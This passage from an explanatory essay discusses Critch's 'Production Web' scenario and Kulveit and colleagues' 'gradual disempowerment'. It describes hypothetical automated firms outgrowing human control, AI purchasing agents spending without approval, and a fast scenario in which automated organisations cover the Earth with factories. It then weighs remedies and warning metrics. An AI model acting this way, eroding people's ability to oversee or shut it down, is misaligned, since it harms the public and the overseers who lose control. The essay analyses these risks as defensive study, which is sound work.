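Spending a few per cent more on people costs a firm little, as Christiano argued, but a lower return costs it much more. Critch's firms would earn lower returns if human meetings slowed them down. Christiano asked why firms that only want to grow should earn more than firms that also want to grow but ultimately serve people. Critch answered that the growth-only firms would be faster, and that firms with the same simple goal could cooperate more easily than countries with complicated values. Christiano pointed out that a firm would usually lose by sharing its discoveries with foreign competitors. They did not settle the point.

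The objection is strong against Critch's original story, which never shows a convincing moment when an AI that serves its shareholders would decide to ruin them. But it is weaker when the harm is spread across many firms. Suppose 1,000 firms draw on the same river, and each can earn an extra $1 million by taking more water. Each firm that does so causes $3 million of damage, spread evenly over the owners of all 1,000 firms. Its own owners bear only $3,000 of that damage, so an AI that serves them alone takes the water. If every firm does this, each group of owners gains $1 million and loses $3 million, even though every AI has made the best choice for its owners given what the others do.

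Aligned AI systems could also help by telling their owners that a limit on water use would leave everyone better off. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, similarly argued that people could have aligned AI design ways for them to cooperate. The owners would still need somebody to enforce the limit, and people who own no shares would have to rely on the state to represent them. Another commenter thought that solving either problem, aligning individual systems or coordinating people, would make the story much less plausible, and Critch agreed.

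### Does slow progress help?

Critch also wrote fast versions of the story. In one, automated organisations that bargain by email have arrangements with almost every major company within 150 days and start covering the Earth with factories in the second year, leaving people very little time to react.

One commenter thought that slower progress would make such failures less likely, since the slow versions happen only if people fail to coordinate for years despite having opportunities. But he expected slow progress to reduce the danger from a single runaway AI system by much more, because people could correct its faults along the way. If progress is slow enough, failures among many systems could make up most of a smaller total risk.

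This argument is reasonable, but it depends on people noticing the harm while they have time. If the goods and services that reached people shrank by 2% a year, they would be down 18% after ten years. The same drop in one week would be a national emergency, but spread over a decade it might look like an ordinary weak economy. Slow progress helps most if people track the figures and agree in advance what level requires action.

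### From the Production Web to gradual disempowerment

Critch developed the story further with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in *TASRA* (2023), which sorts the ways AI could harm society by who is accountable. The Production Web illustrates "diffusion of responsibility", in which no single group is mainly responsible for the technology that does the harm. Critch and Russell count the 2010 flash crash as a real case. Exchanges could cancel the worst trades that evening, but a depleted river can't be restored that way.

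In the new version, the firms' programs learned to pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status by imitating human business leaders. This partly answers Christiano's question about where the harmful goals come from, but it makes the cause more clearly a fault in how people trained the programs. The ending is also less certain. In the best case, people shut the network down and then endure decades of economic hardship, possibly with famine.

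Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from firms to culture and the state. They call the result *gradual disempowerment*, a loss of human influence that can happen without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or an AI seizing power. Their central claim is that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to function. A company whose workers strike has to negotiate, and a government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and productive. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, companies and governments have less reason to serve people, even if elections continue.

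Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. All the owners in the table above become much richer as their shares fall, so they are disempowered only in the relative sense. They could still struggle to meet basic needs if AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy. An owner who is 83 times richer can buy less farmland than before if its price has risen 1,000-fold.

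A government can't necessarily rescue people from automated firms. If it taxes the firms and pays everyone an income, people can buy food again, but they then rely on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue and pay less attention to their citizens. The comparison is useful, but Norway is still a democracy despite its large oil revenues. It probably matters whether strong institutions exist before the money arrives.

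*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts like the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is a weakness because mass unemployment or a series of accidents could provoke strikes, bans or a collapse in demand long before the process was complete. Another critic argued in an online discussion that people would have AI representatives to look after their interests and warn them in time. This argument is close to Christiano's objection, and it works best for people who can afford a good representative and have some power to act on its advice.

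### Which remedy attacks which premise

Kulveit and colleagues concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. But several partial remedies would each weaken a different part of Critch's argument.

| Remedy | Premise it attacks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identities | Outsiders cannot understand the firms | Shows who traded, not why |
| Liability | Output drifts from human interests | Hard to apply when thousands of firms each do a little harm |
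| Controlled markets | Nobody can stop the firms | Firms gain by trading elsewhere |
| Limits on speed | Automated firms outcompete the others | Countries without limits attract business |

An *agent identity* is a registered name that links a software agent to the person or company responsible for it. With such identities, investigators could see that 400 apparently separate buyers belong to one owner. Identities also make *liability* workable, because people who are harmed need someone to sue. If owners must pay for the damage their agents do, careless automation becomes less profitable. But in the river example, a court would have to work out the share of each of 1,000 firms. A fine based only on the harm to a firm's own shareholders would not change the firm's behavior. A tax on water or a fixed quota would work better.

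A *controlled market* lets agents trade only on a platform with its own rules, records and circuit breakers. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), a team largely from Google DeepMind, describe markets of AI agents as "sandbox economies". They classify these economies by whether somebody designed them deliberately and by how easily their effects pass into the human economy. They expect a vast agent economy with few barriers to emerge by itself on the present course. The designs they discuss include auctions that share resources fairly, markets organised around a common goal, and technical systems for trust and accountability.

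The barrier is hard to maintain in a supply chain. Agents that trade computing time among themselves can stay inside a closed market, but an agent can't get motors for a factory without affecting the real economy. A controlled market for physical goods can therefore delay, record or limit trades, but it can't contain their effects.

*Limits on speed* reduce the advantage of removing people. Suppose an automated firm can agree a large contract in a minute and a firm with human managers needs three days. The automated firm is more than 4,000 times as fast. If the law adds a one-day waiting period to all such contracts, the automated firm takes about one day and the other takes four, so it is only about four times as fast. The waiting period also gives a person time to read the contract. The rule would need a minimum contract size, because it would work badly for small urgent orders, such as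 a replacement part for a stopped machine.

On a larger scale, Critch and Russell want governments to test and regulate algorithms as they do food and drugs, and companies to report their use of computing and communications as they already report their use of money. One or more institutions would monitor the "algorithmic economy" as a whole and assess whether people could still shut it down or redirect it. Reports on computing alone would reveal little about what the firms traded. Regularly testing whether people can still shut the system down addresses the central problem directly, but it is also the hardest remedy to carry out, because the only way to test this fully is to shut the system down.

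### What would count as evidence

Several measurements could show whether the world is moving toward the Production Web. One is the share of trade that takes place between automated firms, though the example with the 90 cents shows that a high share can be harmless. Statisticians would therefore also have to trace goods to their final buyer. A much stronger warning would be a rise in the share of steel and electricity that never contributes, even indirectly, to anything people use. That share might include the electricity used by a data centre that only plans the construction of more data centres, but not the electricity used by one that runs a hospital's software.

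Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much those systems spend without supervision. A firm could start by tracking its own AI purchasing agents. If those agents spend 2% of the firm's budget without approval this year and 30% three years later, its managers have given up a good deal of control, even if every purchase was sensible.

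The *time needed to return to manual operation* matters most for essential goods, and it has to be compared with how long supplies last. If a town has five days of food in its shops and warehouses and an automated distributor needs 30 days to hire and train people to replace its software, the town would be short of food for 25 days. Jaguar Land Rover's staff still knew their jobs after five weeks, but a firm that dismissed its planners ten years ago can't call them back. A distributor could run one warehouse by hand for a day each year and record how many orders it completes. If the number falls every year, the firm is losing its ability to work without its machines.

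*Factories that build their own robots* would be evidence that firms need fewer people to expand. In the fast version of Critch's story, each factory takes six hours to assemble and then starts five more each day. One factory would become about 280,000 in a week if mines, power stations and chip plants could grow as quickly. For real factories, the most useful figure is the supply of the scarcest part that people still control. For example, a network might make every part of its 10,000 robots except one chip. If a tenth of the robots need a new chip each year and the network has 2,000 in stock, the chip's makers could still stop the network by refusing to sell it more, but all 10,000 robots would keep running for two years.
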